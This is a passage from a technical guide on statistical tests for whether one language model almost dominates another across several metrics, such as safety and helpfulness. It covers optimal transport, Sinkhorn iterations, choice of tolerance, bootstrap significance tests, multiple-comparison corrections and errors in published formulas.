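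Checking for exact dominance is simpler still, because it is a maximum flow problem. Each of A's outputs sends 1/N of the flow, and only to outputs of B that it equals or beats on every metric. A dominates B if all the flow can reach B's outputs without any of them receiving more than its own share. In the harmless/helpful example, at most 84% of the flow can get through, so A must fall short on at least one metric in the other 16% of pairs.

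Range and Østerdal (2017) give a linear-time method for two metrics. Small numerical shortcuts can change the result, however. Müller and Wiesel reran an example from that paper, which compares two normal distributions on finer and finer grids. The original check ignored probabilities below one in a million, and it kept finding dominance on grids where the exact calculation found violations in the tails.

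For larger problems, Müller and Wiesel use an auction algorithm. One model's outputs act as bidders and the other's as objects. Each unmatched bidder takes the object with the best value for it at current prices and raises that object's price, possibly displacing an earlier bidder. The process repeats with smaller price steps until the matching is within a chosen error of the optimum. The algorithm's running time grows linearly with the number of metrics. Müller and Wiesel applied it to 365 daily records with 24 measurements each.

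### Why the joint statistic includes a penalty

Rioux and colleagues give two reasons for not using exact transport. The linear program is large, and the error in estimating a transport cost from $n$ outputs scored on $d$ metrics generally shrinks only like $n^{-1/d}$. With nine metrics, halving the error could take $2^9 = 512$ times as many outputs, compared with four times as many for an ordinary average.

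The estimate of W also tends to be too large, because two random samples look further apart than the models they come from. The estimate of D is right on average, so with the plain hinge, small samples pull the ratio towards one half. The problem is worst for continuous scores on many metrics. If only a few score vectors are possible, the error shrinks at the usual rate as the sample grows.

Their remedy is entropic regularization, which changes the problem to

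$$\mathrm{OT}_{h,\lambda}=\min_{\pi}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_\pi[c(X,Y)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu\otimes\nu)\Big\}.$$

Here π is a coupling, and μ ⊗ ν is the coupling that matches outputs at random. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is 0 for random matching and grows as the matches become more specific. For a fixed λ above 0, the estimation error shrinks like $n^{-1/2}$, although the constant depends on the number of metrics. *Multidimensional Stochastic Dominance Test Based on Center-outward Quantiles* (2025) uses the same penalty in a different joint test, also for faster convergence.

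The faster rate applies to the penalized cost, which differs from the exact cost. As λ goes to 0, the penalized cost approaches the exact cost, and Rioux and colleagues bound the gap by roughly dλ log(1/λ) plus a multiple of λ. As λ grows, the best coupling approaches random matching. Because the cost is a sum over metrics, its average under random matching depends only on each metric's marginal distributions. A large penalty therefore removes the information about dependence between metrics that the joint test is meant to use.

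The ratios below are for A over B and use the plain hinge. The middle column shows the original harmless/helpful example. The last column keeps the same pass rates but makes the metrics independent in both models, so that A dominates.

| Penalty λ | Original example | Independent metrics |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.44 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Very large | 0.47 | 0.47 |

With λ = 0.1, the ratio is worse when A dominates than when it doesn't. This happens because the penalty is added to both the numerator and the denominator. In the independent case, it adds about 0.08 to both the shortfall of 0 and the total difference of 0.04, outweighing both. Any positive λ has some effect like this, because the numerator is 0 only if every output from A is at least as good as every output from B on every metric.

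One can also find the coupling with the penalty but report only the cost of its matches, which gives 0.02 for the dominating case at λ = 0.1. However, the limit theorem that justifies the test covers only the value that includes the penalty.

### Sinkhorn iterations

The penalized problem has a fast solution because its best coupling always has the form

$$P_{kl}=a_k\,K_{kl}\,b_l,\qquad K_{kl}=e^{-C_{kl}/\lambda},$$

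where $C_{kl}$ is the cost of matching A's output k with B's output l. Cheap matches get large values of K and expensive ones get values close to 0. At λ = 0.1, for example, a match that costs 0 has K = 1 and a match that costs 1 has K = 0.000045. Only the multipliers $a_k$ and $b_l$ remain to be found, which means 2N unknowns in place of N². Sinkhorn's algorithm finds them as follows.

1. Set every $b_l$ to 1.
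2. Choose each $a_k$ so that row k of P adds up to 1/N.
3. Choose each $b_l$ so that column l adds up to 1/N. This slightly disturbs the rows.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the row and column totals are both right to within a small error.
5. Add up $P_{kl}C_{kl}$ over all matches, and add λ times the divergence of P from random matching.

The evaluator runs this once with the cost from h and once with the cost from $\bar h$, then divides the first result by the second. Each pass takes about N² operations, which graphics processors handle well.

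### Replacing the hinge with a smooth cost

The authors' limit theorem, which they use to attach a margin of error to the ratio, needs a cost with several continuous derivatives. The number is ⌊d/2⌋ + 1, or five for nine metrics. The plain hinge has a corner at 0, and the second derivative of the squared hinge jumps there, so neither is smooth enough. Rioux and colleagues instead use the logistic cost

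$$h(z)=\log\big(1+e^{\beta z}\big).$$

For large β, the softplus penalty is close to β times the hinge, and the factor β cancels in the ratio. But a tie on one metric adds log 2, or about 0.69, and even a clear lead adds a small positive amount, so full dominance does not give a ratio of 0.

The effect is large when ties are common, as they are with pass/fail metrics. These are the same two cases as before:

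| Cost | Original example | Independent metrics (A dominates) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, β = 0.2, no penalty | 0.499 | 0.499 |
| Logistic, β = 8, λ = 0.1 | 0.472 | 0.462 |
| Logistic, β = 8, no penalty | 0.469 | 0.447 |
| Logistic, β = 100, no penalty | 0.448 | 0.202 |
| Hinge, no penalty | 0.444 | 0 |

In the logistic rows, a dominant model does not necessarily have a ratio near 0. Two identical models have a ratio of exactly one half without a penalty, and slightly more with a small penalty. Ratios computed with different values of β or λ are not comparable, so a tolerance set for one choice of values should not be used for another.

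The paper also mentions a smooth cost function that is 0 whenever A is at least as good: $h(z)=e^{-1/z}$ for positive z and 0 otherwise. Without a penalty, this function would give a ratio of 0 for full dominance. However, it gives small shortfalls almost no weight. Its value is 0.37 for a shortfall of 1 but only 0.00005 for a shortfall of 0.1, so the evaluator would have to choose the units of each metric with this in mind.

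The logistic cost also shares the hinge's limitation in two-model comparisons. For any z, h(z) − h(−z) equals βz exactly. Reversing the roles of A and B therefore changes the average cost of every coupling by the same amount, βD, and leaves the penalty and the denominator alone. It follows that

$$\varepsilon(B,A)-\varepsilon(A,B)=\frac{\beta D}{\mathrm{OT}_{\bar h,\lambda}}.$$

For any β and λ, the model whose mean scores have the higher sum gets the smaller violation ratio. With three or more models, the denominators differ from pair to pair, so a ranking by average violation ratio can differ from a ranking by mean score.

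### When β is small, the ratio only measures averages

For small β, even the size of the ratio carries no information about dependence. The logistic cost then has the expansion

$$\log(1+e^{\beta z})\approx \log 2+\frac{\beta z}{2}+\frac{\beta^2z^2}{8}.$$

Drop the last term and add up over the d metrics. The average cost of any coupling is d log 2 − βD/2, because the average of the gaps $y_i-x_i$, summed over metrics, is −D. All couplings cost the same, so minimizing over them does nothing. In the denominator, the terms in β cancel and leave 2d log 2. The ratio is therefore

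$$\varepsilon(A,B)\approx\frac12-\frac{\beta D}{4d\log 2}.$$

This is the unweighted sum of the mean leads, on a different scale. The penalty does not change the result because, at this level of approximation, random matching gives as low a value as any other coupling and incurs no penalty. In the harmless/helpful example with β = 0.2, the formula gives 0.5 − 0.0014, which matches the first row of the table above.

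Dependence affects only the terms in β² and higher powers. The approximation is good when β times the typical gap between scores is well below 1, so whether a given β is small enough depends on the units of the metrics. Rioux and colleagues used β = 0.2 and λ = 0.1 to rank 12 language models, whose average violation ratios all fell between 0.463 and 0.559. An evaluator who sees ratios this close to one half should check whether ranking by mean score gives the same order, though the ratios alone don't prove that the approximation holds.

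### Choosing β and λ

Rioux and colleagues studied the two settings on artificial data with five metrics. They drew each of X's scores from a standard normal distribution, then created Y's scores by shifting each of X's by a random amount between 0 and 1, up with probability p and down otherwise. They took 100 samples each of X and Y and repeated the experiment 100 times, comparing the penalized logistic ratio with the exact hinge ratio for different values of p.

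The ratio approached the exact ratio as λ fell from 2 to 0.1 with β fixed at 8, and as β rose from 1 to 8 with λ fixed at 0.1. In every case the ratio was close to a linear function of p. The paper concludes that λ should be as small and β as large as possible.

The experiment supports that advice but is not evidence that the ratio detects dependence between metrics. The moves were independent across metrics for every value of p, so only the marginal distributions changed. The mean gap between Y and X on each metric is (2p − 1)/2, which is linear in p, so by the small-β formula a ratio that measured only averages would also have produced a straight line. A more informative experiment would hold the marginal distributions fixed and vary only the dependence between metrics.

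Numerical underflow limits how far an evaluator can follow the advice. Sinkhorn's algorithm uses the matrix $K = e^{-C/\lambda}$, and C grows with β. With β = 8 and λ = 0.1, a shortfall of 2 on a single metric contributes a factor of $e^{-160}$, or about $10^{-69}$, which rounds to 0 in single precision. If a whole row of K becomes 0, the algorithm divides by zero. The paper's rule of thumb is to set β first and raise λ if the calculation becomes unstable.

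Raising λ, however, moves the coupling towards random matching, so it is better to first try double precision or a version of the algorithm that stores the logarithms of the multipliers. If N is no more than a few thousand, the evaluator can also compute the exact hinge ratio once on the full data as a check. A large gap between the exact and approximate ratios means that the result is due to the settings rather than the models.

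### Errors in the printed formulas

Someone who implements the method directly from the paper by Rioux and colleagues will get wrong answers, because several printed formulas conflict with its definitions. In the notation used here, with A as the model that may dominate, they are:

| Formula | As printed | Consistent with the definitions |
|---|---|---|
| When the cost is zero | exactly when x ≤ y | exactly when y ≤ x |
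| Cost matrix in the algorithm | $h(x_k-y_l)$ | $\sum_i h(y_{l,i}-x_{k,i})$ |
| Matrix for the total difference | $C_{kl}+C_{lk}$ | $C_{kl}+\sum_i h(x_{k,i}-y_{l,i})$ |
| Penalty in the numerator | uses the coupling for the total difference | uses the coupling for the shortfall |

An earlier preprint also reverses the difference in the one-metric formula, but the conference version gives the formula correctly. Müller and Wiesel state the condition on the cost correctly, although Y is the dominant side in their notation.

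The reversed cost matrix is the most serious error because it turns "A over B" into "B over A", which would put the worst model at the top of a ranking. The formula for the total difference pairs outputs incorrectly. It adds the cost of matching A's output k with B's output l to the cost of matching A's output l with B's output k, so the result depends on the order of the rows, and the formula fails if the tables have different lengths. The mistake in the penalty matters less when λ is small.

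The paper's code is in the repository IBM/stochastic-order-eval and may not have the errors in the printed algorithm. A few tests can check any implementation. With the hinge cost and no penalty, the harmless/helpful example should give 0.444 for A over B and 0.556 for B over A. If 1 is added to every score in a copy of a table, the ratio should be 0 for the copy over the original and 1 for the original over the copy. With the logistic cost and no penalty, two identical tables should give one half. Shuffling the rows of either table should not change the result.

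## Setting the tolerance

To decide whether A "almost dominates" B, the evaluator must choose a tolerance, which is the largest violation ratio at which the claim still holds. The tolerance allows for small violations, but on a joint ratio it also determines how large a gain on one metric must be to make up for a loss on another, including a loss on safety.

### What a tolerance means on one metric

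Almost dominance comes from finance. *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers* (Leshno and Levy, 2002) compares one dollar for certain with a gamble that pays a million dollars with probability 0.99 and nothing otherwise. Nearly everyone would take the gamble, but it does not dominate, because someone who sees no value in money beyond the first dollar would prefer the certain payment. Leshno and Levy consider such preferences extreme and define a weaker order that ignores them.

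Their ratio takes the area where A's cumulative distribution function is above B's (the thresholds that A is less likely than B to exceed) and divides it by the total area between the two curves. On one metric this equals the plain-hinge ratio, because measuring across scores or across percentiles gives the same area.

Leshno and Levy prove that, for e below one half, this ratio is at most e exactly when A's average value is at least B's under every increasing function u whose steepest slope is at most 1/e − 1 times its flattest. Here u gives the value an evaluator places on each score, and its slope at a given score is how much one more point is worth there.

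The bound comes from the evaluator in the class who is hardest on A. This evaluator gives points their highest value, M, wherever A is behind, and their lowest value, m, wherever A is ahead. Let V be the area where A falls short and T the total area. The evaluator still rates A at least as highly as B if MV ≤ m(T − V), which rearranges to V/T ≤ m/(M + m). Setting M/m to 1/e − 1 makes the right-hand side equal to e.

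A tolerance of 0.05 therefore covers evaluators for whom a point is worth up to 19 times as much at one score as at another. The limit falls to 4 times at a tolerance of 0.2 and to 1 at 0.5, where every point has the same value and the rule only compares means.

In the earlier example of five marked answers, A's worst mark is 1 and B's is 3, but A leads by 8 marks in total on the other four. The plain-hinge ratio is therefore 2/10, or 0.20. An evaluator who gives the marks between 1 and 3 four times the weight of the others is indifferent between A and B, because 2 × 4 = 8. One who gives them five times the weight prefers B.

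The argument for ignoring extreme preferences is weaker for safety than for money. Someone who stopped valuing money after one dollar would be odd, but an evaluator can reasonably care far more about avoiding severe failures than about improving an answer that is already safe. On a five-grade severity scale, an evaluator who values avoiding the worst grade 100 times as much as moving from the second-best grade to the best needs a tolerance below 0.01.

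Leshno and Levy also proposed a version for evaluators who value each extra point less as scores rise. *Revisiting Almost Second-Degree Stochastic Dominance* gives a counterexample to their theorem for this version and corrects the definition, so software should not use the original condition.

### Squared and regularized ratios

The slope bound does not hold for the squared hinge. Suppose B always scores 1 out of 10, while A scores 0.9 on 99% of outputs and 10 on the other 1%. The squared-hinge ratio is 0.0099/0.8199, or 0.012, so A almost dominates B at a tolerance of 0.05. But A's mean is 0.991, so even an evaluator who values every point equally prefers B. The plain-hinge ratio is 0.52, so A correctly fails the test at the same tolerance.

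With a logistic cost, even a dominant model can have a ratio near one half. If A's outputs can be matched with B's so that A scores exactly one point higher on every metric, the ratio without a penalty is 0.43 at β = 0.2, the value Rioux and colleagues used to rank 12 language models. A would therefore fail at a tolerance of 0.05 or 0.2 even though it fully dominates B. Anyone interpreting a tolerance through slopes should compute the plain-hinge ratio without a penalty.

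### What a tolerance means on several metrics

For the plain hinge without a penalty, the slope interpretation extends to several metrics, but a single bound covers all of them. S is the smallest average shortfall of any coupling, and G is A's average gain in the coupling that attains it. With the plain hinge, that coupling also minimizes the total difference, so the violation ratio is S/(S + G).

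Suppose that one more point on any metric, at any level, is worth at least m and at most M to an evaluator. A's gains are then worth at least mG and its shortfalls take away at most MS, so the evaluator rates A at least as highly as B whenever MS ≤ mG. As before, this condition is equivalent to the ratio being at most m/(M + m). Conversely, if the ratio is above this limit, some evaluator who values every extra point between m and M prefers B, by the duality theorem of optimal transport.

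In the harmless/helpful example, the ratio for A over B is 0.16/0.36, which gives a slope bound of 1.25. An evaluator at this bound gives an output that passes only one metric 4/9 of the value of an output that passes both, so the second pass adds 5/9, or 1.25 times as much as the first. This evaluator values A at 0.64 + 0.36 × 4/9 = 0.80, the same as B.

The bound also limits how much more one metric can matter than another. A tolerance of 0.1 on a joint ratio covers only evaluators who value one point of safety at no more than nine points of capability, whatever scales the scores use. Evaluators who value safety more than that may disagree with the verdict.

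Müller, Scarsini and colleagues, in *Multivariate Almost Stochastic Dominance* (a title also used by Tsetlin and Winkler in 2018), avoid setting this trade-off rate between metrics by bounding the slopes on each metric separately. A weighted sum of the metrics has a constant slope on each one, so it satisfies their bounds however large one weight is compared with another. A model with a lower mean safety score can therefore never almost dominate in their sense, because an evaluator who puts nearly all the weight on safety prefers the other model.

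*Multivariate Almost Stochastic Dominance* also describes the order through simple transfers, which decision makers can use to work out their own bounds. For a safety metric, one might ask an evaluator whether they would accept a 1% chance of losing one point in return for a 9% chance of gaining one point elsewhere on the same scale. An evaluator who would accept this trade no matter where on the scale the loss and gain fall has a slope bound of at most nine.

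### How researchers have chosen tolerances

Leshno and Levy call the tolerance subjective and suggest finding it by experiment. The experimenter would offer people two gambles, raise the top prize of one until 95% of the people chose it, and calculate the violation ratio at that point.

*Do Cryptocurrency Hedge Funds Outperform Stocks and Bonds for Most Investors?* (Chen and Huang, 2022) reports estimates from two studies of this kind. Levy and colleagues used the lottery choices of 400 people, and Huang and colleagues used more than 900,000 records of the deductibles that drivers chose for car theft insurance. The last column gives the slope bound for each tolerance.

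| Whose choices the tolerance fits | Tolerance | Slope bound |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery subjects | 5.9% | 16 |
| 95% of policyholders | 7.32% | 13 |
| 99% of policyholders | 4.05% | 24 |
| All policyholders | 0.14% | about 700 |

Including the last 1% of policyholders makes the tolerance 29 times smaller, so a tolerance that suits "most" people may be far too loose for the most cautious. The policyholders were also making choices about their own money, so those choices give little guidance on how much harm to others is acceptable in return for more capable answers.

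Guo, Wong and Zhu (2013), in *Make Almost Stochastic Dominance really Almost*, warn that with a limit of one half, even a very small difference between two distributions can count as almost dominance. They recommend fixing a much smaller limit in advance, such as 5%. For a group, they describe finding the largest violation each member would allow, then concluding that A almost dominates only if the actual violation is below every member's limit. On a safety panel, the strictest member would therefore set the tolerance.

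The software package deep-significance tests for almost dominance on one metric, using the squared ratio. Its documentation treats a result below 0.5 as a win for A but recommends a threshold of 0.2. Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2022), in *deep-significance*, based this advice on simulations with 5 to 20 normally distributed scores per model. They measured how often the test declared a winner between identical models, and how often it missed a real difference in means of one third of a standard deviation:

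| Threshold | False wins | Missed differences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3–6% | 84–87% |
| 0.5 | 17–22% | 44–65% |

The package compares the threshold with an upper confidence bound on the ratio rather than the ratio itself, which makes the test more cautious.

These simulations support 0.2 as a way to limit chance errors in very small samples, but they do not show how large a real violation is acceptable. With 5,000 outputs per model, sampling error is much smaller, but a threshold of 0.2 still allows a real violation of nearly 0.2. An evaluator should control sampling error through the confidence level and sample size, and choose the tolerance as if the true distributions were known.

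### How a less safe model can pass

Suppose A's outputs can be matched with B's so that A is worse by s on safety and better by g on capability in every pair. In this matching, the average squared shortfall is s² and the total squared difference is s² + g². No other coupling gives a lower value for either, because the average gaps are the same in every coupling and uneven gaps have larger squares on average. The squared-hinge ratio is therefore

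$$\varepsilon(A,B)=\frac{s^2}{s^2+g^2}.$$

On scales from 0 to 1, suppose A's safety deficit s is 0.1 and its capability gain g is 0.3. The ratio is 0.01/0.10 = 0.10, so with a tolerance of 0.1, A almost dominates B despite being less safe in every pair. If g rises to 0.9, the ratio falls to about 0.012, although A is no safer than before. A developer could therefore help a less safe model pass the test by making it more capable.

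With the plain hinge, the ratio is s/(s + g), which is 0.25 in the first case and 0.10 in the second. At a tolerance of 0.1, A now fails the first comparison but still passes the second. The ratio also depends on how each metric is scaled. If capability is scored from 0 to 10, the squared ratio in the first case is 0.001.

For each tolerance, the table shows how many capability points model A must gain for each safety point it loses to pass the test.

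| Tolerance | Plain hinge | Squared hinge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 3 |
| 0.05 | 19 | 4.4 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 9.9 |

The same problem arises with pass/fail metrics. Suppose A is unsafe on 3% of tasks and completes 80%, while B is unsafe on 1% and completes 50%, with safety and completion independent in both models. A's shortfall is 0.02 and its gain is 0.30, so the ratio is 0.02/0.32, or about 0.06, under either hinge. A therefore passes at a tolerance of 0.1, even though it is three times as likely to be unsafe. It fails at 0.05, but would pass at that tolerance too if it completed 90% of tasks.

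Near-duplicate capability metrics also make the test easier to pass. If A loses 0.1 on safety and gains 0.15 on capability, the squared ratio is 0.31 with one capability metric but 0.10 with four that measure the same thing.

### Remedies and their limits

A very small tolerance still allows a safety loss, but requires a larger capability gain to offset it. With the squared hinge and a tolerance of 0.01, a model can lose 0.05 on safety and still pass if it gains 0.5 on capability. A model that is 0.05 safer but 0.01 less capable has a ratio of 0.04 and fails. In small samples, a model that truly dominates may also get a ratio above 0.01 by chance.

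Another option is to give safety more weight. Multiplying the safety scores by 3 raises the squared ratio in the first case from 0.10 to 0.50. If capability has a fixed range, a large enough weight also limits the total safety loss a passing model can have. For example, with one capability metric from 0 to 1, a safety weight of 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, A fails if it is worse on safety by more than 0.033 in every pair. But the same weight can let a model pass despite a large loss of capability. A model that is 0.1 safer and 0.3 less capable has a ratio of 0.08 and passes.

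Computing a separate ratio for the safety metrics prevents capability from compensating for worse safety at all. In the example, A's ratio on safety alone is 1, whatever its capability. But the ratio would also be 1 if A were worse by only 0.0001, because it measures the direction of the differences, not their absolute size. With several safety metrics, fewer privacy leaks can still make up for more toxic answers.

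Gains can also offset losses within a single safety metric. Suppose B always scores 0.9, while A scores 1 on 99% of outputs and 0 on the other 1%. The plain-hinge ratio is 0.08, so A passes at a tolerance of 0.1 despite its complete failures. The squared ratio is 0.45, because squaring gives more weight to large shortfalls. Squaring is stricter than the plain hinge when losses are few and severe, but more lenient in the earlier case of a small loss on every output and a larger gain in capability.

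The evaluator can limit the size of the loss directly by reporting the average safety shortfall and requiring it to be below an absolute value, say 0.02. This shortfall is the numerator of the plain-hinge ratio for the safety metric alone. In the example, it is 0.1 no matter how much A gains in capability. For a pass/fail metric, it is the increase in the failure rate. But an average shortfall of 0.01 could mean that every output is slightly worse or that 1% of outputs are a full point worse, so rare severe failures need their own limit. The later section on safety decisions covers non-inferiority margins, which set limits of this kind for individual metrics.

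### Showing the verdict at different tolerances

Without sampling error, the verdict changes only once as the tolerance rises, when it reaches the violation ratio. *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* (2024) calls this point the minimum violation ratio. *Almost Dominance* (2023) proposes a coefficient that likewise gives every tolerance at which almost dominance holds. If an evaluator publishes the ratio, readers can apply their own tolerances.

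It is more informative to show how the verdict also depends on the other choices. For a model that is 0.1 less safe and 0.3 more capable in every pair, the results are:

| Analysis | Ratio | Passes at 0.05 | Passes at 0.1 | Passes at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, squared hinge | 0.10 | no | yes | yes |
| Joint, plain hinge | 0.25 | no | no | yes |
| Joint, squared hinge, safety × 3 | 0.50 | no | no | no |
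| Safety only, either hinge | 1 | no | no | no |

A reader who saw only the first row at a tolerance of 0.1 would not know that A was less safe. With real data, each row also needs a confidence interval. If the interval runs from 0.07 to 0.13, the data support almost dominance at tolerances above 0.13, count against it below 0.07, and are inconclusive in between.

### Fixing the choices in advance

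The evaluator should fix the tolerance, cost and scaling before seeing any results, since changing any of them can reverse the verdict. The report can include other settings as sensitivity checks, but it should identify the one chosen in advance. Rioux and colleagues consider a fixed tolerance meaningful for comparing two models, but note that when ranking many models, it is hard to know beforehand which tolerance will separate them. For rankings, they also offer a relative test that needs no tolerance.

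An evaluator can choose a tolerance by first deciding what trade is acceptable. An evaluator who would give up a point of safety only for at least k points of capability needs a tolerance of 1/(1 + k) with the plain hinge, or 1/(1 + k²) with the squared hinge. For k = 50, these are about 0.02 and 0.0004. If no gain in capability would justify a loss of safety, no tolerance above 0 on the joint ratio can enforce that, and the evaluator should set a separate limit on safety.

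## Running the test and finding the sample size

A violation ratio computed from a few thousand outputs is an estimate, and another set of prompts would give a different number. A significance test checks whether the estimate is far enough below the tolerance that chance is an unlikely explanation. The steps, in order, are:

1. Fix the metrics, scales, cost function, tolerance and significance level.
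2. Choose the number of prompts, using a small pilot.
3. Run both models on the same prompts and compute the ratio in both directions.
4. Resample the prompts about 1,000 times, recompute the ratios each time, and take their standard deviation.
5. Compare each ratio with a cutoff somewhat below the tolerance.
6. If there are more than two models, correct for the number of comparisons.
7. Report both ratios with their intervals, including for pairs with no clear verdict.

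### The null hypothesis

Rioux and colleagues use "A does not almost dominate B" as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless there is strong evidence against it. An evaluator can therefore declare that A almost dominates B only with good evidence, and a sample that is too small leads to no conclusion. Checking whether B almost dominates A requires a separate test.

Some tests reverse this. *Almost Dominance*, which covers single metrics, takes almost dominance as the null, so a small sample will usually fail to reject it. Beare and Clarke (2022) also take dominance as the null in *Modified Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney tests of stochastic dominance*. They tested whether Canadian family incomes in 1986 dominated those in 1978, with more than 8,000 families in each year. For income before tax, the standard version of their test gave a p-value of 0.19, which does not reject dominance. A more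 powerful version gave 0.04, which rejects it at the 5% level. Someone who took a failure to reject as showing dominance would therefore have drawn opposite conclusions from the two versions.

### The limit theorem and the bootstrap

Rioux and colleagues prove that with n outputs per model, the error in the estimated ratio is approximately normal for large n:

$$\sqrt{n}\,\big(\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon\big)\;\to\;N(0,\sigma^2).$$

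The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The scores are sub-Gaussian, which means that extreme values are about as rare as in a normal distribution, or rarer. Scores with a fixed range always satisfy this, but running times or financial losses may not.
- The cost function is smooth, like the logistic cost.
- The regularization penalty λ is above 0 and stays fixed as n grows.
- Each model's outputs are independent of one another and of the other model's outputs.

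A margin of error based on the theorem covers sampling error but not the bias from the penalty or from the logistic cost.

The theorem doesn't cover the exact hinge ratio, because the hinge has a corner at 0. For a single metric, *Almost Dominance* handles a similar corner with a modified bootstrap, and *Tests for almost stochastic dominance* gives conditions under which bootstrap estimates are reliable. An evaluator who bootstraps the exact joint ratio should check the error rate by simulation, as described below.

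The variance σ² depends on the unknown score distributions, so Rioux and colleagues estimate the sampling error with a bootstrap. The evaluator draws n outputs with replacement from each model's table, recomputes the ratio, and repeats this many times. The standard deviation of the recomputed ratios estimates the standard error of the original ratio. Rioux and colleagues prove that the bootstrap works under the same assumptions, provided σ² is above 0.

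### The decision rule

At the 5% level, the evaluator concludes that A almost dominates B if

$$\hat\varepsilon \;\le\; \varepsilon_0 - 1.645\times \mathrm{SE},$$

where $\varepsilon_0$ is the tolerance and SE is the bootstrap standard deviation. Suppose the ratio is 0.40, its bootstrap standard deviation is 0.03 and the tolerance is 0.5. The cutoff is 0.5 − 1.645 × 0.03 = 0.451, so A passes. With a tolerance of 0.42, the cutoff would be 0.371, and A would fail even though its ratio is below the tolerance.

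An equivalent method adds the margin to the ratio. This gives an upper confidence limit of 0.40 + 0.049 = 0.449, and A passes at any tolerance above that.

### Errors in the published test

The algorithm printed in the paper by Rioux and colleagues makes the cutoff far too lenient. It divides the standard deviation of the bootstrap ratios by √n, even though that standard deviation is already the standard error. With 5,000 outputs per model, the margin in the example shrinks from 0.049 to 0.0007 and the cutoff rises from 0.451 to 0.4993. If the true ratio were exactly 0.5, A would pass about 49% of the time instead of 5%.

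The algorithm that Nitsure and colleagues print for single scores has the same extra factor. Ulmer and colleagues give the correct version. With n outputs from one model and m from the other, they multiply the bootstrap deviations by $\sqrt{nm/(n+m)}$ before taking the standard deviation, then divide the standard deviation by the same factor in the decision rule. With 5,000 outputs per model, the factor is 50, so a standard deviation of 0.03 becomes 1.5, and the division returns it to 0.03.

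The confidence interval in the paper by Rioux and colleagues also contains a mistake. Its upper limit should be twice the estimate minus the 5th percentile of the bootstrap ratios, but the printed definition uses the 95th. In the example, the printed formula gives an upper limit of 0.351, which is below the estimate, instead of the correct 0.449.

An evaluator can catch such errors by running the test on data where neither model is better. To create this data, the evaluator flips a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' rows. The evaluator then tests whether either model has the lower ratio. Over many repetitions, a correct test at the 5% level finds a winner in each direction about 5% of the time, while a test with the extra √n finds one nearly every time.

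### Resampling shared prompts together

The theorem assumes that the two models' outputs are independent, but models that answer the same prompts tend to find the same ones hard. For large samples, the error in the ratio is approximately an average over prompts:

$$\hat\varepsilon-\varepsilon\;\approx\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[a(X_i)+b(Y_i)\big].$$

Here $a(X_i)$ is the contribution of A's output on prompt i, and $b(Y_i)$ is the contribution of B's. A hard prompt lowers both models' scores, and the two drops push the ratio in opposite directions, so the contributions partly cancel. Resampling the models separately ignores this cancellation and usually makes the margin of error too wide. If the models tend to fail on different prompts, separate resampling can make the margin too narrow and produce false wins.

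Resampling prompts rather than individual outputs, and keeping every model's results for each prompt drawn, preserves the correlation between models. Suppose two models each pass a check on 80% of 1,000 prompts, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. Resampling each model's outputs separately gives a standard error of 1.8 percentage points for the difference in pass rates, while resampling them jointly by prompt gives the correct 1.3. Separate resampling would need twice as many prompts for the same precision.

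Beare and Clarke prove that joint resampling works for their one-metric test. They draw a separate set of random weights for each sample when the samples are independent, and a single set for both samples when the data are matched pairs. They show that standard critical values for independent samples do not apply to matched pairs. In their simulations with 500 pairs, the test detected real differences more often as the correlation within pairs rose from 0.25 to 0.75.

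Rioux and colleagues do not prove the equivalent result for the joint ratio. Their algorithm resamples each model separately, even though their 12 models answered the same instructions. Nitsure and colleagues note that the two models' variances cannot simply be added when both models answer the same prompts. The approximation above suggests that joint resampling also works for the joint ratio, because resampling this way reproduces the variation of the whole sum in brackets.

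Joint resampling affects only the margin of error, not which outputs the coupling can match.

### Comparing many models

The absolute test described so far compares a violation ratio with a fixed tolerance. For rankings, Rioux and colleagues also use a relative test, which Nitsure and colleagues introduced for single scores. It averages each model's violation ratios over all the other models. One model beats another if its average is significantly lower, which the evaluator tests by bootstrapping the difference between the two averages.

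The relative test needs no tolerance, but it tests a different hypothesis. With two models whose ratios add up to 1, it is the same as an absolute test with a tolerance of 0.5, as Nitsure and colleagues point out. Since the plain hinge and the logistic cost always favour the model with the higher sum of mean scores, the relative test for two models tests which has the higher total mean. A paired t-test on each prompt's total score would test the same hypothesis.

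With three or more models, the verdict on A and B can depend on which other models are in the pool. Suppose three models always get these scores:

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety | Average ratio, A and B only | Average ratio, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.325 |
| B | 5 | 7 | 0.60 | 0.300 |
| C | 5 | 6 | – | 0.875 |

These are plain-hinge ratios. A beats B when they are the only models, but adding C puts B ahead. C is a slightly less safe copy of B, so B dominates it completely, whereas A falls short of C on safety. A developer could therefore improve its model's rank by entering a slightly worse copy.

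#### Correcting for multiple comparisons

Comparing every pair of 12 models in both directions takes 12 × 11 = 132 tests. At the 5% level, several would find a winner by chance if all the models were equally good. Rioux and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests to keep the chance of any false win at 5% or less. This raises the multiplier in the decision rule from 1.645 to 3.37. In the earlier example, the cutoff falls from 0.451 to 0.399, so the ratio of 0.40 no longer passes.

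Holm's method gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer winners. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/132, the next smallest with 0.05/131, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Rioux and colleagues prefer Bonferroni because it applies the same threshold to every pair.

After such a correction, the evaluator should not read the cutoff from the bootstrap percentiles. The corrected level is about 1 in 2,600, and 1,000 resamples are too few to estimate how often such rare results occur. They are enough to estimate the standard deviation to within about 2%, but the test then relies on the normal approximation being accurate far into the tail.

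#### What a Borda ranking hides

Rioux and colleagues turn the pairwise results into one ranking with a Borda count, which here ranks models by how many others they beat. Suppose A beats C and D, B beats only D, and the test between A and B has no winner. A then ranks above B because the pool includes C, but this doesn't show that A is better than B, since the two may be incomparable.

The win count is also the same for "neither dominates" and "not enough data", since neither adds a win. A grid showing the verdict for every pair shows which one applies, and it is still readable with 12 models.

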